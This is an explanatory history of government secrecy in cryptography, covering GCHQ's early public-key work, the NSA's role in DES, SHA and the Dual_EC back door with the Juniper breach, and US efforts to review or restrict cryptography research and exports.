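GCHQ therefore kept its documents secret for up to 28 years but had the ideas to itself for only two to six and a half years. This should caution anyone who expects a mathematical lead to last, but one case cannot establish a general rate of rediscovery. The case is also unusually visible, because the academics published their findings and historians can date them. A rival agency that rediscovered a way to attack a cipher would have good reason to keep it secret, so the first agency might never know that its lead had ended.

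The comparison with attacks is also limited because public-key cryptography was mainly a protective invention. GCHQ's silence kept people from having a new way to protect their messages, but it did not make existing messages easier to read. Rediscovery was therefore good news for almost everyone, which would not be true of an attack. Codebreakers, however, stood to lose if the protection spread. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, worried in 1979 that public-key methods would make commercial encryption devices harder to break.

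### Reasons for silence, and what it cost

Ellis wrote in his 1987 history that most scientists want to publish first because their work gains value by spreading. He thought cryptography was different because it is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. Cryptographers therefore worked in closed communities, large enough for colleagues to check each other's work, and released their secrets only when further secrecy clearly had no benefit. By that standard, GCHQ could have released the mathematics in 1977, because adversaries could already read it in American publications.

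GCHQ stayed silent to hide how closely it worked with the NSA, according to LinuxSecurity's summary of an interview with Cocks and GCHQ's former chief scientist Ralph Benjamin. Publishing the papers might have revealed that relationship even after the mathematics was common knowledge.

GCHQ's managers had also ruled out a patent, which would have required them to publish the details, and they doubted that anyone could patent mathematics. When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent in 1976, Williamson wanted to announce the British work and block them, but his managers refused. Singh writes that they had begun to regret their refusal by the early 1980s. In 1996 the company that sold RSA products was bought for $200 million.

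The agency also gave up the chance to influence what other people built. Companies began selling public-key products in about 1985, and public standards followed. Researchers working openly did much of the testing that Williamson had wanted. Cocks lists several weaknesses they found in ways of using RSA, including a 1996 attack that recovers the secret exponent by timing the computer's calculations. GCHQ could read all this work, but outsiders could not ask its experts what they already knew.

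The public's loss is harder to judge. Campbell argues that the secrecy made the world less safe because engineers who needed the method for arms control did not have it. A leading American designer of systems for checking treaties first learned of it from *Scientific American* and started work immediately. By 1986, RSA was protecting monitoring equipment around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Earlier publication might have brought this forward by a few years, but slow computers would have held these engineers back, as they did GCHQ. The episode does show how narrowly secret knowledge can spread. The NSA knew about the British work by October 1976, but an American working on nuclear security still learned the idea from a magazine.

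The inventors lost most of the credit. Cocks could tell only his wife, who also worked at GCHQ. Even the NSA page that honoured them in 2021, *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, attributes Cocks's factoring method to Ellis.

### How the story came out

Diffie heard a rumour about the British work and in September 1982 went to Cheltenham, where GCHQ is based, to ask Ellis about it. The two surviving accounts of their conversation in a pub disagree. In Singh's version, Diffie finally asked how Ellis had invented public-key cryptography, and Ellis whispered that "you people did much more with it than we did". Ellis, who had good reason to assure his employer that he had given nothing away, wrote in a classified memo that he had replied, "That is what you did. Who said I did?"

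GCHQ nearly released the work in 1984, when it was trying to win customers outside the military and diplomatic services. Then Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, embarrassed the government with his memoir *Spycatcher*, and senior managers became unwilling to disclose the work. The secret became a nuisance as academics kept asking Cocks about the rumours. In 1997 he was due to speak about RSA to experts who might ask whether he had invented it, and GCHQ policy would have required him to deny it.

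The agency changed the policy and put Ellis's history on its website that December. On 16 December the American cryptographer Matt Blaze alerted a mailing list to it in *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (Blaze 1997), calling it the most interesting paper he had seen in a while. Cocks gave his talk two days later, about three weeks after Ellis's death on 25 November.

Historians could not immediately check the claim because GCHQ published retyped versions of the papers and would not provide the originals. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, complained that nobody could rule out later improvements. Diffie and other leading cryptographers accepted the claim in substance. In 2016 GCHQ released two of Ellis's 1970 papers alongside a speech by its director at MIT, as The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public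 key cryptography* reported. A scan of Ellis's original report, stamped SECRET, contains the same argument as the 1990s version.

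## Unexplained choices in American encryption standards: DES, SHA and Dual_EC

While GCHQ kept its invention secret, the NSA was helping to write public encryption standards. Outsiders could see what the agency had chosen but often not why. In a cipher in the 1970s, a hash function in the 1990s and a random-number generator in the 2000s, cryptographers found a design choice that nobody would explain and had to decide whether to trust it. The first two choices protected users. The third almost certainly gave the NSA a way to read users' messages, and hackers later took over a copy of it.

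### The tables inside DES

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the data that passed between its cash machines and a central computer. Without encryption, a thief who tapped the line could record the message that authorised a payout and resend it until the machine was empty. IBM's cipher became the US government's Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in 1977. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by one of the cipher's designers for an IBM journal, recounts this history and explains that the government published the whole method but not the reasons for its design. People also knew that the NSA had advised IBM, and many suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that only the designers could use.

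DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key. It splits the 64 bits into two halves and puts them through 16 rounds. Each round mixes one half with some of the key bits, passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, and combines the output with the other half. Each S-box turns six bits into four. The S-boxes are the only part of the cipher that simple algebra cannot undo, so a weakness in them would weaken the whole cipher, but nobody would explain how they had been chosen.

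### How differential cryptanalysis works

An attacker who traces one message through DES soon cannot work out its bits, because DES mixes in unknown key bits before every S-box. Differential cryptanalysis avoids this problem by tracing the difference between two messages. Mixing the same key bits into both messages flips the same positions in each, so the difference does not change. For example, two inputs that differ only in their last bit still differ only in their last bit after DES mixes in the key.

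An S-box does change the difference, but unevenly. For any input difference there are 32 possible pairs of inputs. In Coppersmith's example, which uses the first S-box and the input difference 110100, eight of the 32 pairs produce the output difference 0010, and half of the 16 conceivable output differences never occur. An attacker can link likely steps like this into a pattern that runs through most of the cipher. The attack then has four stages.

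1. The attacker chooses many pairs of messages with the same starting difference and gets the target's machine to encrypt them under its secret key.
2. The attacker keeps the pairs whose encrypted versions fit the expected pattern.
3. For those pairs, the pattern and the encrypted text together show which differences came out of the S-boxes in the last round. The encrypted text also shows which message bits went into that round, before the key bits changed them.
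4. The attacker looks up which S-box inputs could have produced those differences and works back to the key.

Two table entries from Biham's (2014) lecture slides, *Differential Cryptanalysis*, illustrate the last stage. Suppose the six message bits going to the first S-box are 000000 in one message and 000001 in the other, and all four output bits differ. Only four inputs can produce that result: 011110, 011111, 101010 and 101011. Because the first message's bits are all zero, mixing them with the six key bits leaves the key bits unchanged, so the key bits must be one of those four values.

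Now suppose a second pair has message bits 101101 and 100100, and only the last output bit differs. Only the inputs 110011 and 111010 fit. Combining 101101 with each gives 011110 and 010111 as the possible key bits. Only 011110 appears on both lists, so the attacker has found six bits of the key.

Most pairs do not follow the pattern, so the attacker needs an enormous number of them. The best pattern for DES sends a difference through three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. These S-boxes produce the required output difference with probabilities of 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32, which multiply to about 1 in 234. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers who began publishing the method in 1990, found that the pattern has to hold for only 12 of the 16 rounds. The difference must therefore pass through the S-boxes correctly six times, which happens for about one pair in 234^6, or roughly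 2^47.

Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* describes its attack as the first on the complete cipher that took less work than trying every key. Cryptographers therefore considered DES broken, but the attack was hardly practical because it needs about 2^47 chosen messages. Coppersmith points out that the target's own machine would have to encrypt more than 10^15 bytes (over a thousand terabytes) of text picked by the attacker. An attacker who tries all 2^56 keys can do the work on their own machines.

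### What IBM knew in 1974

The attack needed so much text because IBM had designed DES to withstand it. Coppersmith's team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". One of their design rules required that changing a single input bit of an S-box change at least two output bits, so that differences spread to more S-boxes in the next round. Another allowed at most eight of the 32 pairs with a given input difference to share an output difference. Every S-box that a pattern passes through therefore cuts its chance of success by a factor of at least four. The team had also identified the three-box pattern that Biham and Shamir would later use, and arranged the S-boxes to make it as unlikely as possible.

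Coppersmith writes that IBM decided to stay silent after discussions with the NSA. Publishing the design rules would have revealed the technique, which worked against many ciphers, and reduced the United States' advantage over other countries. According to an encyclopedia article, *Data Encryption Standard*, Walter Tuchman of IBM recalled that the team numbered its documents and locked them in safes because the government considered them classified. People still disagree about how much of the design came from the agency. Tuchman insisted that the NSA had not dictated "a single wire", but Schneier credited it with changes that made DES stronger.

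IBM's silence did little harm to DES users, because the designers had built in the protection before anyone relied on the cipher. Users of other ciphers were worse off. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke the four-round version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, by comparing the encryptions of related messages. In 1990 Sean Murphy showed that 20 chosen messages were enough. NTT's designers might have avoided this weakness if IBM had published in 1974, but so might the designers of Soviet ciphers, which was presumably the NSA's concern.

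The lead lasted about 15 years, much longer than GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography, perhaps partly because few academics studied ciphers in the 1970s. Schneier (1994), in *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA*, called the release of DES the agency's biggest mistake in cryptography, because it gave a generation of outsiders a serious cipher to analyze. By the late 1980s, several of them were approaching the same attack.

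Mitsuru Matsui soon went further with a related attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needed about a tenth as much text and could use any text the target happened to encrypt. Coppersmith recalls that IBM had a design rule that helped against this attack but lacked a stronger one that would have helped more. The NSA may have known about linear cryptanalysis too, but if so, its advice did not lead IBM to adopt the stronger rule.

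### The 56-bit key

The NSA also weakened DES, although people often tell the story of the S-boxes as a vindication of the agency. According to a history that the NSA later declassified, the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Losing eight bits made brute force 256 times easier.

Critics didn't need inside knowledge to object to the length of the DES key. In 1977 Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours.

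DES therefore resisted sophisticated cryptanalysis but could be broken by brute force on an expensive machine, which suited an agency with a very large budget. Few others could have afforded the machine at first, but the price of computing kept falling until anyone could exploit the weakness. Because the key length was public, users could protect themselves in the meantime. Some encrypted everything three times with two keys, which raised the work needed for a brute-force attack to about 2^112 operations.

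### One rotation added to SHA

In May 1993 NIST adopted the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), which the NSA had written. SHA turns a file into a 160-bit fingerprint for use in digital signatures. On 22 April 1994 NIST announced that NSA researchers had found a "minor flaw" in the algorithm and that a correction would follow. NIST said SHA was less secure than people had thought but still extremely reliable, and it expected companies to keep using existing products until the correction took effect.

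That July, NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994) printed the exact line that would change, but mentioned only a "technical flaw" without describing it. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 180–1, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (1995), which brought the new version, SHA-1, into force on 2 October 1995, did not describe the flaw either. Cryptographers began calling the old version SHA-0. For more than 17 months, the NSA had known what was wrong with the official standard while its users had not.

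The change was tiny. SHA reads a message in blocks of 16 words, each 32 bits long, and expands every block to 80 words. It makes each new word by combining four earlier ones with XOR. SHA-1 adds a step that moves every bit of the new word one place to the left and puts the leftmost bit at the right-hand end. Schneier noted at the time that this took one extra line of low-level code.

An attacker can defeat a hash function by finding a collision, which is two different inputs with the same fingerprint. For a 160-bit fingerprint, this should take about 2^80 attempts, far fewer than 2^160, because any matching pair will do. For the same reason, a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday.

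In *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* (1998), Chabaud and Joux, two researchers at a French defence laboratory, described a shortcut for attacking SHA-0. The attacker changes one bit of the expanded message, then changes five more bits over the next five steps to cancel the effect. If every cancellation works, the original and altered messages have the same fingerprint. But the attacker can freely choose only the first 16 words of the expanded message. The expansion determines the other 64, so the changes must follow a pattern that the expansion will reproduce.

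That search is easy in SHA-0 because each bit of an expanded word depends only on the bits in the same position in the original words. The problem therefore splits into 32 identical smaller ones, each with only 2^16, or 65,536, possible inputs. A computer can try them all, and 128 meet the basic conditions. With the best pattern they found, Chabaud and Joux could expect a collision after about 2^61 attempts, half a million times fewer than 2^80.

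The added rotation moves bits between positions, so an attacker can no longer treat each position separately. Chabaud and Joux had patterns for SHA-0 with about 30 initial changes. For SHA-1, they concluded that there was very probably no usable pattern with fewer than 100. Each change reduces the chance of success by a factor of at least four, so an attack with 100 changes would take at least 4^100, or 2^200, attempts, far more than ordinary guessing.

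The single rotation blocks one attack so thoroughly that it was very probably added for that purpose. Chabaud and Joux also mention a report that the NSA had found a way to produce collisions in fewer than 2^80 attempts. Their own attack needed 2^61, which was out of reach for almost everyone in 1994. If the NSA's attack was about as strong, NIST's reassurance that year was reasonable, but users had no way of knowing that.

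Schneier suggested that the NSA had adapted SHA from MD4, a hash function by Ronald Rivest of MIT, because it did not want academics to learn from one of its own designs. He thought the mistake arose because this meant skipping the agency's long internal review. SHA appeared only two years after MD4, whereas the NSA said it had spent five years designing and analysing its cipher Skipjack. If Schneier was right, the agency's wish to hide its methods helped to create the flaw.

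This is the closest precedent for repairing a system without naming what is wrong with it, and it went well. Conditions were favourable, since the standard was a year old when NIST announced the problem and the repair was one line of code. Every cryptographer in the world could see from the repair where to look, but outsiders still took about three years to find the attack, first a Chinese researcher in 1997 and then Chabaud and Joux. The repair went on protecting users long after the flaw was known. When researchers announced in 2004 that they had completely defeated SHA-0, NIST could reply that nobody had found a collision in SHA-1, and nobody did until 2017.

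### The secret relation in Dual_EC

Encryption needs numbers that an attacker cannot guess. A computer gathers a little real randomness and uses a generator to stretch it into as many numbers as the computer needs. It sends some of them openly, for example to label a connection, and uses others as secret keys. An attacker who sees the open ones must not be able to work out the rest.

In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four random number generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC), the NSA had supplied. Dual_EC uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve such as P-256. The generator's state is a secret number. To get an output, it adds together that many copies of Q, using the curve's addition rule, and it does the same with P to get its next state.

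The danger is easier to see with powers than with curves. Suppose Q is 3, P is 5, and the generator divides every result by 17 and keeps the remainder. If the state is 7, the output is the remainder of 3^7, which is 11, and the next state is the remainder of 5^7, which is 10. If the person who chose these numbers picked Q first and then calculated P as the remainder of 3^5, they know a secret exponent, 5, that links Q to P. When they see the output 11, they can calculate the remainder of 11^5, which is 10. This is the next state, and from it they can calculate everything the generator will produce.

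Anyone else would first have to work out which power of 3 gives 5. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the same problem being hard to solve with real curve points. The real generator also drops 16 bits from each output, but an attacker who knows the secret number can try all 65,536 possibilities.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft announced this at a cryptography conference in August 2007, in a presentation titled *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They replaced Q with a point whose secret relation to P they knew, and in every trial, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They wrote in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door, but that they could not tell whether Q's designer knew the secret because nobody had explained where Q came from.

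### Who had noticed before 2007

Several people already knew about the problem. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs the history from emails and drafts that later became public. In October 2004 John Kelsey, who was editing the standard at NIST, asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where Q came from. Johnson answered that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. The designers could have generated Q in a way that made such a secret much harder for anyone to know, but Johnson wrote that the NSA "kyboshed this idea" and had forbidden him to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

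By January 2005 two people connected with Certicom, a company that specialised in elliptic curves, had discovered the attack. They apparently did not report it to the committee working on the standard, though Certicom sought patents on ways to exploit the weakness and to avoid it. Ferguson told the committee about the attack in 2005. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST then added an appendix on how users could make their own points, but advised them not to and would not certify products that used such points.

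Cryptographers had other reasons to avoid Dual_EC. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and by May 2006 two groups of researchers had shown that its output was measurably uneven. NIST still approved it that June.

People still disagreed about Dual_EC after the Microsoft warning. In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, Schneier (2007) told readers not to use it under any circumstances, but he could not understand why the NSA would put such an obvious back door in a generator that was too slow for anyone to want. Another writer, in the web discussion *Is there a backdoor in NIST’s SP800-90 Dual Ec pseudorandom number generator?* (2007), thought a back door was unlikely. NIST wrote to Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it did not change the standard. The cryptographer Matthew Green later said that the back door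 was "deniable", though not subtle, in a thread that Muffett reproduced in *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming*.

### What the Snowden documents added

The government had given companies reasons to use a bad generator, which explained Schneier's puzzle but was not visible to outsiders in 2007. On 5 September 2013 three news organisations reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. According to the *New York Times*, the NSA had written the standard, engineered its weakness and privately called the effort to get it adopted internationally "a challenge in finesse". That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default generator in a widely used software library.

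NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual_EC in September 2013 and dropped the generator the next year. Cryptography Engineering's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) notes that RSA also warned developers against using Dual_EC, its own default. By 2013 developers had had six years of public warning, but dozens of commercial software libraries still included the generator.

Bernstein and colleagues then tested the back door by putting their own points into real software and trying to recover the keys of encrypted web connections. A 16-processor cluster needed under three seconds for one version of RSA's library and about an hour for another. The researchers posted their results in April 2014. A month later Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, claimed in a talk that nobody had managed to do this. He also said the agency had wanted Dual_EC in the standard only so that it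 could use the generator itself. That would not explain why it paid RSA to make Dual_EC the default for other people.

Nobody has published the secret number for the official points, so the proof that the NSA planted a back door is incomplete. But the leaked memos, the payment and the order not to discuss a safer Q all suggest that it did. The evidence from a March 2007 revision is more ambiguous. The 2006 version let programs mix extra input into the state, which often disabled the back door, and the revision added a step that made it work again. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* presents the theory that the NSA noticed the problem and got NIST to fix it. NIST said the change was meant to protect past outputs if someone stole the generator's state, but a simpler change would have done that better.

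### Juniper and "nobody but us"

Codebreakers use the phrase "nobody but us", or NOBUS, for a weakness they think they can safely leave in place because no adversary could find or use it. Dual_EC looked like an ideal case, because even an adversary who knew all about the back door couldn't use it without solving the elliptic-curve problem. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015), which collects cryptographers' reactions to later events, includes the remark that the designers had accepted huge compromises to get this protection.

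Juniper Networks, an American company, sold NetScreen devices, which protect private connections between offices. Its customers included American military agencies and nine of the world's ten largest telecommunications companies. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reports, citing three employees and a former intelligence official, that the Pentagon made Dual_EC a condition of some future contracts. Juniper's engineers knew of the suspected back door but added Dual_EC in 2008 because NIST had approved it and a large customer wanted it.

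Juniper used its own Q, which it has never explained. It also meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have hidden the numbers an attacker needs. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a later study based on taking the software apart, describes how a programming error skipped the second generator. The same 2008 release lengthened the random numbers that the devices sent openly from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes, so the change made the attack possible.

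In 2012 somebody broke into Juniper's network and replaced Q with a different point. Anyone who knew the secret behind the new Q could then record a customer's traffic and decrypt it. Bloomberg attributes the intrusion to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations without conclusive evidence.

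The intruders kept the mechanism but replaced the point Q with their own, so they could use the back door without solving the elliptic-curve problem or stealing anything from the NSA. The "nobody but us" judgement had covered the risk that an adversary would find the secret number, but not the risk that one would replace the point it belonged to. Nobody testing the devices could have noticed the change, because the output looked just as random with either Q. Adding a back door to ordinary software would have meant rewriting much more of it, with a greater risk of discovery.

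Juniper shipped the altered software for about three years. After the Snowden reports, it assured customers that they were safe because it used its own points and a second generator. By then the intruders had substituted their own points, and the second generator had never run. Juniper found the tampering in December 2015 and at first only restored its old Q. It agreed to remove Dual_EC only after the researchers' findings reached the press.

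No victim has come forward, and Juniper says customers cannot tell whether anyone read their traffic. In 2018 the NSA told Senator Ron Wyden's staff that it had written a "lessons learned" report on the affair. According to Bloomberg, the agency later said it could not find the document. The NSA lost another secret in the same decade when outsiders obtained and published EternalBlue, its tool for attacking Windows computers.

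### Telling a repair from sabotage

| Unexplained choice | What outsiders could see | When they learned more | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES S-boxes, 1970s | The tables, but not the design rules | Attack published from 1990, IBM's reasons in 1994 | Stronger |
| DES 56-bit key, 1970s | Everything that mattered | At once | Weaker |
| SHA rotation, 1994 | The exact line that changed | 1998 | Stronger |
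| Dual_EC points, 2006 | The points, but not their origin | Warning in 2007, leaked documents in 2013 | Open to whoever knew the secret |

To outsiders, the DES S-boxes and the Dual_EC points looked much the same, since both were tables of numbers that the NSA had influenced and would not explain. Diffie, Hellman and five colleagues studied the S-boxes closely and by 1976 had worked out several of IBM's design rules. They saw that the tables were not random, but without knowing about differential cryptanalysis, they could not tell whether the structure was there to help users or to harm them.

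Outsiders could say more about SHA, because anybody could compare the two versions and a one-place rotation gave the NSA almost no room to hide a secret. With Dual_EC, the designer could choose freely among an enormous number of points, and Shumow and Ferguson showed exactly what a dishonest designer would gain. The NSA could easily have removed the doubt by deriving Q from a published starting value by a fixed recipe, so that nobody would know its relation to P. By late 2007, a careful user had good reason to choose one of the other three generators, even without evidence about the agency's motives.

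In December 2026, the NSA advised operators to replace several methods without saying which were weak. Advice to stop using a method is generally safer to follow than advice to adopt one. If the warning is mistaken or insincere, the user has wasted money on a migration but is no less secure, as long as the replacement is sound. There is more reason to trust the replacements here than there was to trust Dual_EC, because NIST chose them through a public competition. The SHA correction is also a reason to take such a warning seriously, since the NSA found a fault in its own work and had it repaired.

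The record is less reassuring about NIST as a check on the NSA. NIST said it dropped Dual_EC because it no longer fully trusted the assumptions behind the generator's security. It had been unable to test those assumptions earlier. In a draft of the Dual_EC section, Kelsey wrote that he had reached the limit of his competence and asked for help from, among others, "one of the NSA guys".

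## How the United States tried to review cryptography research before publication

American officials could shape encryption standards because the government issued them, but they had no similar control over the university researchers who began publishing on cryptography in the 1970s. Over the next 25 years, the NSA and other agencies tried to see this research before publication, and sometimes to stop it. They invoked arms-export law, ordered inventors to keep silent and asked researchers to submit their papers voluntarily.

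### The Meyer letter

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Diffie and Hellman's work. He complained that the IEEE was exporting articles on encryption, a subject covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on selling weapons abroad. Under his interpretation of the rules, a researcher who described a cipher at a public conference might be exporting arms without a licence.

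Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* magazine discovered that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that Admiral Inman, the agency's new director, denied trying to suppress scholarly work. Inman cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium that October. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's alumni magazine, recounts that Hellman had once asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer concluded that publishing was legal but advised the students not to give the talks, because the university could defend a professor more easily. He warned Hellman that if a court found him guilty, "we can't go to jail for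 you". Hellman gave the talks with the students standing beside him, and nobody prosecuted them.

In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took a similar view, advising the White House that the arms regulations were unconstitutional when used to stop private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas. The government kept the regulations in force despite this advice.

### Secrecy orders and research grants

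George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent on it in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida not to disclose its principles to anyone except federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It did not tell him why, for how long, or whether he could appeal. A group of Seattle engineers that included Carl Nicolai received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle one in October.

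In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations called the secrecy order on Davida's invention unjustified. The committee read the law to mean that when a civilian agency has a property interest in an invention, only that agency may request an order. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds university research, had supported Davida's work, yet the patent application still reached the NSA. Inman blamed careless use of the law and told the committee that a board of senior staff now had to agree before the NSA requested an order. The NSA had dropped 62 orders in one year and had seven left, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

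The NSA also tried to influence research before it began. In April 1977 two of its officials told the NSF that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptographic work. NSF staff had already checked and found no such directive, and the officials said they "would have to get a law passed". The NSF agreed to let NSA experts comment on grant proposals but kept the final decision. This did not help the NSA spot RSA because, according to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, Rivest's proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

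In 1980 the NSA objected to new proposals by Rivest and Adleman and suggested that it might fund the work itself. Adleman feared that his results would end up classified. The NSF funded him on condition that he hold back any sensitive results for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT refused the same terms for Rivest and negotiated others. MIT was already sending its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

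### Inman's case and the voluntary scheme

An internal NSA panel told Inman he could do nothing, seek a new law or seek voluntary cooperation. He first tried for a law like the Atomic Energy Act, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted one. He then argued publicly for prior review, which was unusual for an NSA director.

The National Security Agency (NSA) had two main worries. Foreign governments might learn from academic papers that their ciphers were weak and switch to ones the NSA could not read. Researchers might also publish a principle that the United States used in its own secret equipment, which would help others attack that equipment. Such equipment stayed in use for decades. Wallerstein writes that some of it in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was then working on codes meant to last until 2030.

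Hellman replied that businesses now needed encryption too, and that weak commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security. Inman also gave researchers a reason to distrust the NSA's assurances. In a 1979 speech, he said claims that the agency had tampered with DES to weaken it were "totally false", although the NSA had pressed IBM for a shorter key.

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They did not seek security clearances, so they could only assume that some secrecy was necessary. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how great the need for secrecy was.

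Under the scheme they recommended in 1981, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would return the manuscripts promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. The scheme was voluntary for authors and publishers, and those who took part did not have to comply.

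Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, when the field produced fewer than 100 a year. It thought two had implications for national security, and Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. The agency still thought it dangerous for the security review and the journal's review to run at the same time, and it feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through. The reviews continued for about a decade. Inman recalled that the system eventually "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

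### Two secrets that were already out

In July 1986 Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, applied for an American patent on a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. Suppose a user's secret is 13. The user publishes 29, the remainder when 13² is divided by 35. To prove they know the secret, the user picks a random number, say 4, and sends its square, 16. The person checking then asks for either the random number or the random number multiplied by the secret.

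If the checker asks for the random number, the user sends 4, and the checker confirms that 4² is 16. If the checker asks for the product, the user sends 17, which is the remainder of 4 × 13. The checker confirms that 17² and 16 × 29 both leave a remainder of 9. The random number disguises the secret, so neither answer reveals it. An impostor can prepare for one request but not both, and so has about one chance in a million of passing 20 rounds. When much larger numbers replace 13 and 29, working back from the second to the first is as hard as factoring.

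In January 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the US Army's request. The order required the inventors to warn every American who knew of the work about the penalties for disclosing it, and to report every foreigner who knew. The inventors were not American citizens, had done the work in Israel, and had spent the previous months presenting it at conferences in Israel, Europe and the United States. The government withdrew the order within days of other researchers and the press learning about it. Shamir and others believed that the NSA had helped get it lifted.

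Voluntary review failed in a different way two years later. Merkle, by then at Xerox, had designed two fast ciphers called Khufu and Khafre. Xerox sent his paper to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But one of the paper's outside reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer who campaigned for privacy, and Gilmore posted it to an internet discussion group in July 1989. The agreement bound only Xerox, which could not retrieve the copies that others already had.

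Merkle presented the ciphers openly the next year. Publication helped potential users, because by 1991 Biham and Shamir had used differential cryptanalysis to break a version of Khafre with about 1,500 chosen messages.

### Export licences for software

Export rules also let officials control scientific meetings. In February 1980 the Commerce Department barred foreign scientists from a California conference on computer technology. It relented at the State Department's urging but still limited what technical data the visitors could receive, according to the House Committee on Government Operations.

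By the 1990s the main dispute was about software. American companies could easily export mass-market programs only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a DES key has 65,536 times as many. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 computers to find the 40-bit key protecting a web connection in eight days. Many companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so they sold the weak one to Americans as well. Under the same rules, the State Department allowed Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography* to be exported, but not a floppy disk containing the source code printed in it.

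Another oddity of the regulations was that they covered ciphers but not hash functions. Daniel Bernstein, who later co-wrote the history of Dual_EC, exposed this as a graduate student at Berkeley by writing Snuffle, a program that turned a hash function into a cipher. Snuffle used the hash function's output to disguise a message, and a recipient with the same key could recreate that output and recover the message.

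In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, and it told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that programmers exchange ideas in source code and that the licence was a prior restraint, an official ban on speech before it happens. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in his favour in 1996. The government put most civilian encryption under the Commerce Department's rules, and Patel ruled against those in 1997. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed with her, objecting that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court.

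That decision never became a binding precedent. The appeals court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Companies could now sell strong encryption in most countries after a one-time review, and programmers could post open source code if they notified the government. Bernstein's lawsuit was not the only pressure on the government, since software firms had lobbied hard for the change because they were losing sales to foreign competitors. That April, another appeals court held that source code is protected speech. Bernstein's case ended in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against him.

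### The legal powers that remain

The **Invention Secrecy Act** of 1951 gives the government its most direct way to silence a private inventor. Patent Office staff check new applications against a list of sensitive subjects and send any that match to a defence agency. The current list is secret, but Nestor (2026) notes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the 1971 version included inflatable boats. If the agency's head believes that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order (Federal Register, 2026).

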